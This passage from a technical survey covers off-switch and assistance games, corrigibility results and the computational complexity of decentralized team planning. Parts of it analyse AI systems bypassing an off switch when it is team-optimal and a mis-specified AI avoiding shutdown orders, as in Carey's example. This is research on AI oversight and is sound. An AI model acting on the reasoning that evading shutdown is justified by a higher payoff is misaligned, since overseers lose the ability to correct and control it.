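| **Assistant sees legacy code** | (3 − 1)/2 = 1 | (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 | 0 |
| **Assistant sees modern code** | (−5 + 5)/2 = 0 | (0 + 5)/2 = 5/2 | 0 |

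The assistant should run legacy code without asking and wait when the code is modern. The pair then earns the average of 1 and 5/2, which is 7/4. The same calculation for the other three policies completes the search:

| Human on 1.0 | Human on 2.0 | Assistant with legacy code | Assistant with modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Allow | Run | Wait | 7/4 |
| Allow | Press | Wait | Run or switch off | 3/4 |
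| Allow | Allow | Run or wait | Any choice | 1/2 |
| Press | Press | Run | Any choice | 1/2 |

The first row is the only optimum. In it, the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal. This could not happen in the original game.

The reason is that the human has to give the same answer for both kinds of code. The right answers for modern code are wrong for legacy code, because she would stop legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. Reversing her answers would suit legacy code, but more is at stake with modern code. The best pair therefore uses her knowledge for modern code and does without it for legacy code. The only remaining mistake is running legacy code on version 2.0, which lowers the payoff by 1 in a quarter of cases. If the two players pooled their information, the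 expected payoff would be 2.

### When one side can decide alone

Waiting is always safe if the AI knows nothing useful that the human doesn't. Garber and colleagues call the AI's observation *redundant* if it adds no information about the state once the human's observation is known. A blurred copy of what the human sees would be redundant, even if she doesn't know what the AI saw.

They prove that if the AI's observation is redundant, some optimal pair has the AI always wait, and if the human's observation is redundant, some optimal pair has it never wait. This holds even if neither of them knows the full state. To see why, let $d = u_a(S) - u_o(S)$ be the gain from letting the action go ahead. A single decision-maker with both observations would let it go ahead whenever $\mathbb{E}[d \mid o^H, o^A]$ is positive, and no joint policy can do better than that. If the AI's observation is redundant,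 then

$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid o^H, o^A] = \mathbb{E}[d \mid o^H],$$

and the human can work out the right-hand side alone. If the AI always waits and she allows the action whenever this number is positive, the pair does as well as the single decision-maker. When the human's observation is redundant, the AI can make the same calculation from $o^A$ and either act or switch itself off.

Changing who sees what in the File Deletion game shows both cases:

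| Human sees | Assistant sees | An optimal policy for the assistant | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Nothing | Always wait | 1 |
| Nothing | Code type | Run legacy code, discard modern code | 1/2 |
| Version | Code type | Run legacy code, wait on modern code | 7/4 |
| Both | Code type | Always wait | 2 |
| Version | Both | Run the code only if it will work | 2 |

The third row is the only one where each side knows something useful that the other doesn't, and the only one where the best pair of policies divides the decision between the two sides.

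The original off-switch game is like the first row. Its state is $U$, the value of the action to the human, and the payoffs are $u_a = U$ and $u_o = 0$. The human observes $U$ and the AI observes nothing. An empty observation is redundant whatever the human knows, so some optimal policy pair has the AI always wait, which agrees with the off-switch theorem.

Between these extremes, giving either side more information never lowers the team's best payoff, but it can make the AI defer more or less.

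The argument for redundant observations assumes that an action has the same payoff whether or not the assistant first asks for approval. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the original game need this assumption too. In the hotel example from the first section, when the assistant was 90% sure the human would like the hotel, asking was better than booking by only 0.5. If the question had taken more than 0.5 worth of her time and attention, the assistant should have booked without asking.

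### When the human ignores why the AI asked

A team-optimal pair of policies also achieves its expected payoff only if the human is willing to play her half. In the File Deletion game her half is easy to play, because her best answers are the ones she would give from the version number alone. Tong's 2026 paper has an example in which her best answers differ from the ones she would give from her own observation alone.

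A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The prior probability that the shelf is damaged is 0.3. The robot can tell from its sensors whether it is, but the operator can't see the readings. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the operator being of a type that would want to stop the grab if the shelf were damaged. For that type, the grab has a payoff of 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. Other operators are content to let the grab go ahead either way. Asking the operator reduces the payoff by 100.

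In the best joint policy, the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, and an operator who minds the damage stops it. Asking when the shelf is damaged gains an average of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320, or 0.3 × 320 = 96 over all cases. But an operator who doesn't infer from the question that the shelf is damaged will rely on her prior, under which the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and let it go ahead. A robot that expects this answer would lose 100 by asking and gain nothing, so it grabs without asking and brings down the damaged shelf.

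In this example, asking is worthwhile for the team if the robot assigns a probability of at least about 12% (100/840) to the operator wanting to stop it. This threshold doesn't depend on the prior probability of damage, because the question itself reveals the damage. The operator who relies on her prior, however, would step in only if that probability were above about 34%.

### Objections to the common payoff

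The analysis so far assumes that the model's payoff is correct. A team-optimal pair maximizes that payoff, so if the payoff omits something the human cares about, the pair may be bad for her. Suppose that in the File Deletion game she minds when code runs without her approval, that each such run lowers her payoff by $k$, and that the model omits this. The computed optimum runs code without asking half the time, so its true value to her is $7/4 - k/2$. If $k$ is more than 1, she would be better off with an assistant that discards legacy code and asks only about modern code, a policy worth $5/4$.

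Garber and colleagues ask why anyone should worry that the AI sometimes bypasses the human if their optimal pairs maximize her payoff by definition. They answer that the payoff function may be only the closest match to what she acts to maximize. Most such functions can't express all of a person's preferences, so an AI that avoids shutdown for a higher payoff may still be a concern. Garber and colleagues want designers to weigh payoff against deference for each use.

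Another response is to give up the single payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers decision problems in which an agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward or take catastrophic actions. Its main negative result is that no single reward function, maximized as a discounted sum, can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction in all such problems. The paper instead uses separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. In the File Deletion game, ranking the human's approval above the task would rule out running code unasked and reduce the pair's payoff from 7/4 to 5/4.

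In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) raises the more basic objection that a programming error might make the AI maximize the wrong payoff. In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The AI doesn't consider that its reward function could be wrong.

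The faulty AI expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action no matter what the human recommends. The result is −50 when $\theta = 1$, which happens in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected payoff is negative whatever the human does.

A shutdown order doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty AI expects at least 2 from carrying on. In the notation of the first section, it believes that $L$, the expected harm in bad cases, is zero, so its incentive to wait, $\min(G, L)$, is also zero. Carey's AI also allows for human error, which makes the incentive slightly negative. The off-switch theorem assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions from the human's actions, but when the AI has the wrong reward function, more evidence from her doesn't correct the mistake.

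Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky one, which yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty AI can avoid receiving the order, the loss of 50 is possible again. A large reward for shutting down removes the incentive to avoid the order, but then the AI with the correct reward function shuts down too, and the payoff is 0 in both cases. Carey also tries giving the AI a reward equal to what it would expect to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the AI's reward and fails if it slightly increases it.

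Carey prefers a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the program has large errors. The AI would also need a reason to keep the module in place. The alternative is an AI with the right uncertainty about everything that could matter. Carey thinks reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so any real system will rely on approximations that can contain mistakes.

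Carey's human and faulty AI have different payoffs, so they are not a team and the theorems don't apply to them. Garber and colleagues accept that their assumptions of common payoffs, free feedback, a single round and a rational human will sometimes fail. They reply that the results are surprising even in this ideal case, which is a reason for great care in real ones. This seems right, because the File Deletion game has no programming error and no irrational human, so correcting those flaws would not produce an AI that always waits. But the reply doesn't answer Carey, because the human benefits when the AI bypasses the switch in the File Deletion game, whereas she loses 50 in Carey's. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

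### Models with conflicting aims

Other models never assume a common payoff. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood study several people who each delegate to their own AI agent, and all the people and agents can have different payoffs. A *control* failure occurs when an agent doesn't do what the person it acts for wants, and a *cooperation* failure occurs when the agents work badly together.

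In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car's own objective gives it 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

| | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

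Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each get 3. If they split up, they would average 4. If both cars maximized that average, they would be a team, and splitting up would be an equilibrium.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be far larger. Even if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays a best response, the only equilibrium can lose almost the whole difference between the ideal and the worst average payoff. This cannot happen in a common-payoff game, because the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, so a unique equilibrium must be the best joint policy.

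One measure of an agent's alignment with its principal rescales both payoff functions so that only preferences matter, then uses the distance between them. It runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. An assistance game fixes the value at 1, whereas the sign error in Carey's example lowers it.

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the information structure of an assistance game but makes the players opponents, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In its example, an attacker on a computer network knows the goal of the attack, such as stealing payment details or disrupting machinery, and the defender has to infer it while protecting the network. The attacker therefore has a reason to act in ways that hide the goal, while the human in an assistance game has a reason to make hers easy to infer. Zhang and colleagues point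 out that the cooperative game can be converted into a problem for a single central decision-maker, but that this is no longer possible when the players are opponents.

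## How hard it is to compute the best joint policy

The File Deletion game has only 36 deterministic policy pairs, so checking them all is easy. If each side had 20 possible observations instead of two, there would be $3^{20} \times 2^{20}$ pairs, about 3.7 quadrillion. A method that doesn't check every pair might still find the best one quickly. To study whether such a method exists, computer scientists ask how fast the running time has to grow with the size of the problem.

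Complexity theorists count a problem as easy if some method solves every case in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time stays below a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP, which includes P, is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether a one-shot team has a joint policy with an expected payoff of at least 2 is in NP, because a computer can calculate the payoff of a proposed policy by going once through the table of observations.

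A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has proved that every NP-hard problem lacks a polynomial-time method.

### Teams that act once

The simplest version of the problem has no payoffs. Two agents each observe something and pick from a short list of options without communicating, and for each pair of observations only some pairs of choices are acceptable. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (1982), showed that deciding whether two policies exist that always give an acceptable pair takes polynomial time if each agent has two options, but is NP-complete once one of them has three. With two options each, every requirement amounts to rules such as "if agent 1 picks A after this observation, agent 2 must pick B after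 that one", and a computer can follow these from one to the next until it finds a contradiction or runs out of rules. With a third option, ruling out one choice still leaves two, so a rule may no longer determine what the agent must pick.

*On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) considers agents whose observations are related. The problem becomes easier if one agent can work out exactly what the other saw, much as an off-switch game becomes easy when one side's observation is redundant. But the problem can stay NP-complete even if each agent can narrow its partner's observation down to two or three possibilities.

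They also studied two sensors that each send one bit to a central processor, which raises an alarm only if both bits are 1. Choosing the sensors' rules to minimize errors is NP-complete, even when someone who saw both readings would never be wrong. The problem becomes easy if the readings are independent given whether there is danger. Each sensor can then rank its readings by how strongly they suggest danger and send a 1 for those above a cut-off. With 20 possible readings per sensor, there are 21 × 21 = 441 pairs of cut-off rules to compare. Without independence, there are $2^{40}$ pairs of rules, about a trillion.

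The sensor problem is a special case of the discrete team problem, so finding the best joint policy for a two-person team is NP-hard even if each member has two actions and the cost is always 0 or 1. Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty to the lack of convexity, which leaves no simple way to test whether a person-by-person optimal policy is also team-optimal. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (1986), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's 1968 problem is also NP-complete, which explained why attempts to solve it by computer had failed.

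### The off-switch game on a triangle

An off-switch game is a very restricted team problem, but it is NP-complete too. Garber and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method for off-switch games would also solve MAX-CUT, which is NP-complete. MAX-CUT is the problem of deciding whether a set of points, some of them joined by lines, can be split into two groups so that at least $k$ lines run between the groups.

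Suppose the human and the AI each see one corner of a triangle, with all nine combinations equally likely. The action is worth 9 if they see different corners and −81 if they see the same one. If it doesn't go ahead, the payoff is 0.

| | AI sees corner 1 | AI sees corner 2 | AI sees corner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human sees corner 1** | −81 | 9 | 9 |
| **Human sees corner 2** | 9 | −81 | 9 |
| **Human sees corner 3** | 9 | 9 | −81 |

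The AI should never act at once, because the expected value of doing so is (9 + 9 − 81)/3 = −21 whichever corner it sees. So at each corner the AI either waits or switches off, and the human either allows the action or presses the switch. If the human allows the action at a corner where the AI waits, the team loses 81/9 = 9 on average, which is more than the 6 × 9/9 = 6 it could gain from all the good cases together.

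The corners where the AI waits and the corners where the human allows must therefore be separate groups. Each side of the triangle that connects the two groups gives one good case, worth 9/9 = 1. Putting one corner in the first group and two in the second gives two such sides, and no split gives three, so the best joint policy is worth 2.

For a graph with $n$ points, the payoffs are $n^2$ for points joined by a line, $-n^4$ for the same point twice and 0 otherwise. Each pair of observations has probability $1/n^2$, so every line between the groups again adds 1. A single overlap lowers the expected payoff by $n^2$, which is more than the $n(n-1)$ that all the pairs of joined points could add. The best expected payoff therefore equals the size of the largest cut. The payoff table has only $n^2$ entries, so translating the graph into a game is quick, and any fast way of solving the game would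 also find the largest cut quickly.

If the two players could pool what they saw, they would act in exactly the six good cases and earn 6, without any search. The problem is hard only because the corners must be divided between two players who can't confer. This difficulty also limits learning, because a fast algorithm that always learned the best pair of policies from simulated play would also solve the planning problem quickly.

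Garber and colleagues point out that the computation becomes easy if the human ignores what she might learn from the AI's decision to wait, because a computer can then work out her policy first and the AI's best response afterwards. But this does poorly on the triangle. The action is worth −21 on average at every corner, so she always presses the switch and the pair earns 0.

### Problems with many steps

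A Dec-POMDP extends the team problem to a sequence of decisions. For two agents it is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, A_1, A_2, T, R, \Omega_1, \Omega_2, O, P_0, h \rangle.$$

The states, actions, transition rule $T$, common reward $R$, observations and observation probabilities $O$ have the same roles as in a partially observable assistance game, and all the sets are finite. There is no separate set of goals, so $P_0$ is a starting distribution over states alone. The *horizon* $h$, which is the number of steps, replaces the discount factor.

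If the policies are deterministic, each $\pi_i$ only has to map agent $i$'s history of observations $\bar{o}_i$ to an action, since the agent can work out its own past actions from what it observed. The value of a joint policy satisfies

$$V(s, \bar{o}_1, \bar{o}_2) = R(s, a_1, a_2) + \sum_{s', o_1, o_2} T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, O(o_1, o_2 \mid s', a_1, a_2)\, V(s', \bar{o}_1 o_1, \bar{o}_2 o_2),$$

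where $a_i = \pi_i(\bar{o}_i)$, $\bar{o}_i o_i$ is the history with the new observation added, and $V$ is 0 after $h$ steps. The expected payoff is the average of $V$ over starting states, with both histories empty.

This formula evaluates one joint policy, but the number of joint policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations. An agent has seen nothing at the first step, has one of two observation histories at the second, one of four at the third, and so on. A three-step policy has to specify an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so each agent has $2^7 = 128$ possible policies.

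| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | $2^7 = 128$ | 16,384 |
| 5 | 31 | $2^{31} \approx 2.1$ billion | $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 10 | 1,023 | $2^{1023} \approx 9 \times 10^{307}$ | $8 \times 10^{615}$ |

The number of histories is exponential in the horizon, and the number of policies is exponential in the number of histories.

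### Why a belief about the state is not enough

A single agent with partial information faces the same growth in histories, but it has a way to compress them. It can keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the current state, and update it by Bayes' rule after taking action $a$ and observing $o$:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

If two histories lead to the same belief with the same number of steps left, the same plan is best after both. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) explains that a team that shares all its actions and observations can likewise keep one joint belief. Without sharing, neither agent can update the joint belief, because the update requires both agents' actions and observations.

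Each agent could keep a private belief about the state instead, but this may discard the information the team needs. Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no with equal probability. A person and an assistant each see a light that is equally likely to be red or green. The lights match if the answer is yes and differ if it is no. Each then presses a red or green button, and they earn 1 if the buttons match when the answer is yes or differ when it is no.

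A red light gives neither of them any information about the answer, which still has probability 1/2. But they win every time if both press the colour they saw, and at most half the time if either forgets the light and keeps only a belief about the answer. If the buttons appeared ten steps later, both would have to remember the light until then.

The light matters because it is evidence of what the partner saw. If the partner's policy is fixed, an agent faces a single-agent problem whose hidden state includes the partner's whole history, so the agent's belief has to cover every history the partner might have. Those beliefs change when the partner's policy changes. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, explain that standard dynamic programming, which works backward from the last step, relies on a single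 decision-maker who never forgets anything, and a decentralized team doesn't have one.

### NEXP-completeness

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied the problem of deciding whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected payoff of at least $K$. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, they prove that this problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, two or more, if the horizon is smaller than the number of states.

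NEXP is like NP, except that a proposed solution may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The table compares the three models under the same horizon condition.

| Who decides | What they observe | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent (MDP) | The state | P-complete |
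| One agent (POMDP) | Partial or noisy information | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents (Dec-POMDP) | Each its own partial information | NEXP-complete |

No polynomial-time algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs, because P and NEXP are known to be different. Such an algorithm might still exist for single-agent problems with partial information, because P and PSPACE have not been proved different. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most experts believe, then the hardest Dec-POMDPs take more than exponential time.

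The horizon condition, $h < |S|$, is needed only to show that the problem belongs to NEXP. It keeps histories short enough that a computer can write down a whole joint policy and evaluate it in exponential time. Without it, a problem could specify an enormous horizon with a few digits, and the policy might be too long to write down in that time. The hardness proof uses short horizons, so problems that also allow longer ones are at least as hard. Bernstein and colleagues left open exactly how hard those problems are.

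The problem is harder still when a team faces an opposing team. Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in *Competition Adds Complexity* (2007) that deciding whether one team can secure a positive expected payoff is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any NP question in one step.

### The tiling proof

The proof of hardness turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of a few types can cover an $n$-by-$n$ board with a particular tile in the top left corner. Rules specify which tiles may go side by side and which may go one above the other. Since $n is given in binary, 21 digits are enough to describe a board $2^{20}$ (about a million) squares wide, and a solution for that board has about a trillion entries. Complexity theorists already knew that this puzzle is NEXP-complete.

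An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, has a simpler version of the proof. The proof works like questioning two witnesses in separate rooms to see whether their stories agree.

1. The environment picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the digits of the first square and agent 2 only those of the second. This takes $4\log_2 n$ steps, or 80 for the million-wide board, and the agents can only watch.
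2. Each agent names a tile for the square it saw.
3. The team loses 1 if the answers couldn't both come from one correct tiling. This happens if the agents saw the same square and named different tiles, if agent 1 saw the corner and named the wrong tile, or if the second square is directly to the right of the first or directly below it and the tiles don't fit. Otherwise the payoff is 0.

If a correct tiling exists, both agents can follow it and never lose, so their expected payoff is 0. Conversely, if a joint policy has an expected payoff of 0, it passes the test for every pair of squares the environment might pick. Passing the same-square tests means that both agents use the same tiling, and passing the other tests means that this tiling is correct. So the team can get at least 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

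On a 2-by-2 board, suppose the corner tile must be black, tiles side by side must differ in colour, and tiles can be stacked only with black above white. The top row must then be black and white, and no tile can go below the white one. The agents do best by agreeing on a tiling with one mistake. One of the 16 equally likely pairs of squares reveals the mistake, so the best expected payoff is −1/16.

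The team problem also has to be small, or the translation would take too long. Recording both squares in the state would require at least $n^4$ states, so the state records only a few running facts, such as whether the squares are the same so far. These facts are enough to check whether the squares are neighbours, because the digits of the two squares arrive alternately, starting with the least significant. The second number is one more than the first if the digits form zero or more pairs (1, 0), then one pair (0, 1), then only equal pairs. For example, 3 and 4 are 011 and 100 in binary, so they give (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1).

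As a result, the number of states grows only as a power of $\log n$. The agents' policies encode the tiling, because they must specify an answer for each of the $n^2$ squares an agent might see.

In this version, some facts about the two squares are hidden from both agents. The 2002 proof shows that the problem is just as hard when the two agents' observations *together* always reveal the state. In that proof, the environment stores only one digit of each agent's square. After the agents name their tiles, they must repeat their squares digit by digit, and the environment uses these answers to check whether the tiles fit. The team is penalized if an agent misreports the stored digit, and neither agent knows which of its own digits will be checked. A single decision-maker with both agents' observations would know the state at every step and face only an ordinary MDP, the easiest case in the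 table.

### What this means for assistance games

A partially observable assistance game is a Dec-POMDP once the human's goal is treated as part of the state, as in the off-switch game. Conversely, any two-agent Dec-POMDP is an assistance game if we call one agent the human and the other the assistant, and let $\Theta$ contain a single goal. Emmons and colleagues therefore note that finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard in general.

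With a single possible goal, the assistant knows exactly what the human wants, but the tiling game is just as hard. Uncertainty about her goal is therefore not what makes the general problem so hard. If both see the whole state and only the goal is private, the problem reduces to one for a single decision-maker.

### Easier classes

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) looks for realistic restrictions that would make decentralized problems easier. In its running example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible without being able to see each other. The problem has *independent transitions* if each robot's movements depend only on its own position and actions. This condition fails if the robots can push the same obstacle from opposite sides. The problem has *independent observations* if neither robot affects what the other sees, which is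 not the case if one of them can light up the other's surroundings with a flashlight.

If both conditions hold and the robots' combined observations reveal the state, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. A robot then can't learn anything from its past about where the other one is, beyond what it could have worked out before they started. It needs to know only its own position and the time, so its policy is a short table that a computer can check quickly. Goldman and Zilberstein give two algorithms that run in polynomial time for some problems in which each action carries a penalty until the agents reach a goal.

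A user and an assistant who work on the same document meet neither condition, since each changes what the other sees and can do next. Restricting the problem to deterministic dynamics may suit them better. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) describes a solver for large problems in which the effects of actions and the observations have no randomness, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the initial state. An assistance game has this form if the human's goal is the main unknown and everything else behaves predictably.

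Letting the agents send messages leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class that Goldman and Zilberstein consider. Messages in their model can carry a penalty, so the agents also have to plan when to send them.

### Approximate solutions

A nearly optimal policy pair would often be good enough, and the tiling proof doesn't rule out a fast method for finding one. On the million-wide board, a tiling with one mistake lowers the team's expected reward by only $1/n^4$, or about $10^{-24}$, an error that an approximate method could tolerate.

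Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, showed that settling for an approximately optimal joint policy doesn't remove the complexity bounds. They used multi-prover interactive protocols, in which, as in the tiling proof, a questioner tests a claim by questioning several provers who can't talk to each other. Such protocols can be designed so that provers who defend a false claim fail often, which leaves a large gap between what a good team and a bad one can earn. Goldman and Zilberstein summarize the result by saying that even approximating the best joint policy remains in the NEXP range.

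This is again a worst-case result, and some families of games that are hard to solve exactly are easy to approximate. In the off-switch games built from MAX-CUT, assigning each point to the human or the AI by a coin flip cuts half the lines on average, so the expected payoff is at least half of the best possible.

### What current solvers can do

Tsitsiklis and Athans warned in 1985 that their results describe the worst case and that a method's average performance may matter more in practice. Average performance is hard to analyse mathematically, so the best evidence comes from running solvers on standard test problems.

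In one of these, Dec-Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Two agents hear noisy clues about which door it is, and at each step each can listen or open a door. With three actions, two observations and a horizon of 10, there are about $10^{976}$ deterministic joint policies. Al-Husseini and colleagues ran RS-MAA\*, which they call the state of the art among exact solvers, on a 12-core desktop processor, and it found the best policy in 271 seconds.

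RS-MAA\* builds policies one decision at a time. It computes an optimistic estimate of what each unfinished policy could still achieve, then extends the policy with the highest estimate. It also merges histories that are equivalent for planning, such as two that contain the same clues in a different order. The running time still rises steeply, from 1 second at horizon 8 to 6 seconds at horizon 9 and 271 seconds at horizon 10. On a problem where two agents push boxes together, the solver took 18 seconds at horizon 4 and ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory at horizon 5.

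Al-Husseini and colleagues also solved a version of Dec-Tiger in which the agents can sometimes share what they know. They proved that problems with such occasional communication are NEXP-complete too, but this version was much easier to solve.

| Communication in Dec-Tiger, horizon 10 | Best expected payoff | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 271 seconds |
| Sometimes | 34.7 | Under 1 second |
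| Always | 60.5 | Under 1 second |

Longer horizons usually require giving up the guarantee of an exact optimum. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) describes a solver whose agents remember only a window of recent observations. The paper also computes an upper limit on the best possible payoff by solving an easier problem in which the agents occasionally learn the true state. Comparing an approximate policy's payoff with this limit helps show how good the policy is when the optimum is unknown.

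Sinha and colleagues give each agent a small fixed memory and improve one agent's policy at a time. Their running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but they guarantee only a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone. They illustrate the risk of settling on a worse joint policy with a game in which two agents earn 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and −10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing A 90% of the time, the first agent to update can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from A and −8.4 from B, so both end up choosing A and earn 2 instead of 6.

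To avoid this, their algorithm starts out optimistic. Instead of the average payoff $X$, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right],$$

which gives extra weight to high payoffs when $\lambda$ is positive. With $\lambda = 1$, the expectation inside the logarithm is about 6.7 for A and 40.3 for B, so the agent switches to B and its partner follows. The algorithm then lowers $\lambda$ to zero, which brings back the ordinary average. It also changes each policy gradually instead of replacing it at once. Both changes matter: in box pushing at horizon 100, the full algorithm earned 2,352, while versions without one or both of them stayed below 800.

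With two memory states per agent, the algorithm came close to the best known results on most of the test problems, including one with a horizon of 2,000. It did worse on Dec-Tiger at horizon 100, where it scored 120, compared with 171 for the best other solvers.

Dec-Tiger is the smaller problem, but it requires more memory. The table shows how much Sinha and colleagues' agents gained from memory at horizon 100.

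| Memory states per agent | Dec-Tiger | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reacts only to the latest observation) | −123 | 2,229 |
| 2 | 120 | 2,352 |
| 4 | 152 | 2,421 |

In box pushing, agents with no memory did almost as well as agents with four memory states. Sinha and colleagues conclude that some of the large test problems are easier than they look, and that researchers need problems in which agents have to remember more. The tiling game is an extreme example of such a problem, because each agent has to remember every digit it sees. Even a small assistance game can likewise be hard if the assistant's best action depends on something the user did many steps earlier.

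## When only the human holds private information

General Dec-POMDPs are hard because each agent has to plan around a history its partner can't see. The basic assistance game has no such histories, because only the human's goal is private. A method from control theory turns games like this into problems for a single decision-maker.

### The common-information method

The members of a team often have some information in common. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only this common information. The right action for a member may depend on something only that member has seen, so the coordinator gives each member a *prescription*, a rule that maps the member's private information to an action.

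In the smallest example, two members both see a shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each member has $2^4 = 16$ policies and the pair has 256. The coordinator sees the shared bit first, then gives each member a rule that maps the private bit to an action. Each member has four possible rules, so the pair has 16. Finding the best pair of rules for each value of the shared bit takes 16 + 16 = 32 evaluations instead of 256.

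In a game with many steps, each round goes as follows:

1. The coordinator starts with a belief about the state of the world and everything the members privately know.
2. It chooses one rule for each member.
3. Each member applies the rule to their private information and acts.
4. The members' common information grows, for example because everyone sees the actions. The coordinator knows which rules it gave out, so it can work out which private information would have led to those actions, and it updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

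If $b$ is the coordinator's belief and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the two rules, the best achievable payoff from step $t$ onward is

$$V_t(b) = \max_{\gamma_1, \gamma_2} \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + V_{t+1}(b') \mid b, \gamma_1, \gamma_2\right],$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief. This is the usual equation for a POMDP, except that the decision-maker chooses rules instead of actions.

The coordinator doesn't have to exist. Its choices depend only on what all the members know, so members who have agreed on the plan in advance can each work out the current rules for themselves. (A real user and assistant usually have no such agreement.)

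The proof depends on choosing all the rules together. If we fixed one member's policy and it depended on every detail of the shared record, the other member's best response might need every detail too, to predict what the first would do. Nayyar and colleagues instead choose both rules at once, and show that the team loses nothing if both members use only the shared belief and their own private information.

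### Reducing the assistance game to a POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this method to assistance games in 2016. The common information consists of the world states so far and both players' past actions. The human's only private information is her goal $\theta$, so her rule $\delta$ assigns an action to each possible goal. The robot has no private information, so its rule is a single action.

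The coordinator's hidden state is a pair $(s, \theta)$, which has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ possible values. With 100 world states and 10 goals there are 1,000, and the number stays the same however long the game lasts. Since everyone can see $s$, the coordinator is really uncertain only about the goal. After the human takes action $a$, its belief becomes

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a]}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta') = a]},$$

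where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, the coordinator rules out every goal for which the human would have done something else. How the world responds to the actions adds no further evidence, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the goal.

The robot sees everything the coordinator sees, so this is also the robot's belief. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depend only on those and her goal. The robot does not need to store the history that led to its belief, and the human can keep track of that belief because she has seen the same actions.

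### Tea or coffee

Suppose a human wants tea or coffee with equal probability. She can reach to the left, which is free, or to the right, which costs 0.1. The robot sees her reach and then serves a drink, for a payoff of 1 if it is the one she wants. The coordinator has four rules to choose from:

| If she wants tea | If she wants coffee | Robot's belief after seeing her reach | Expected payoff |
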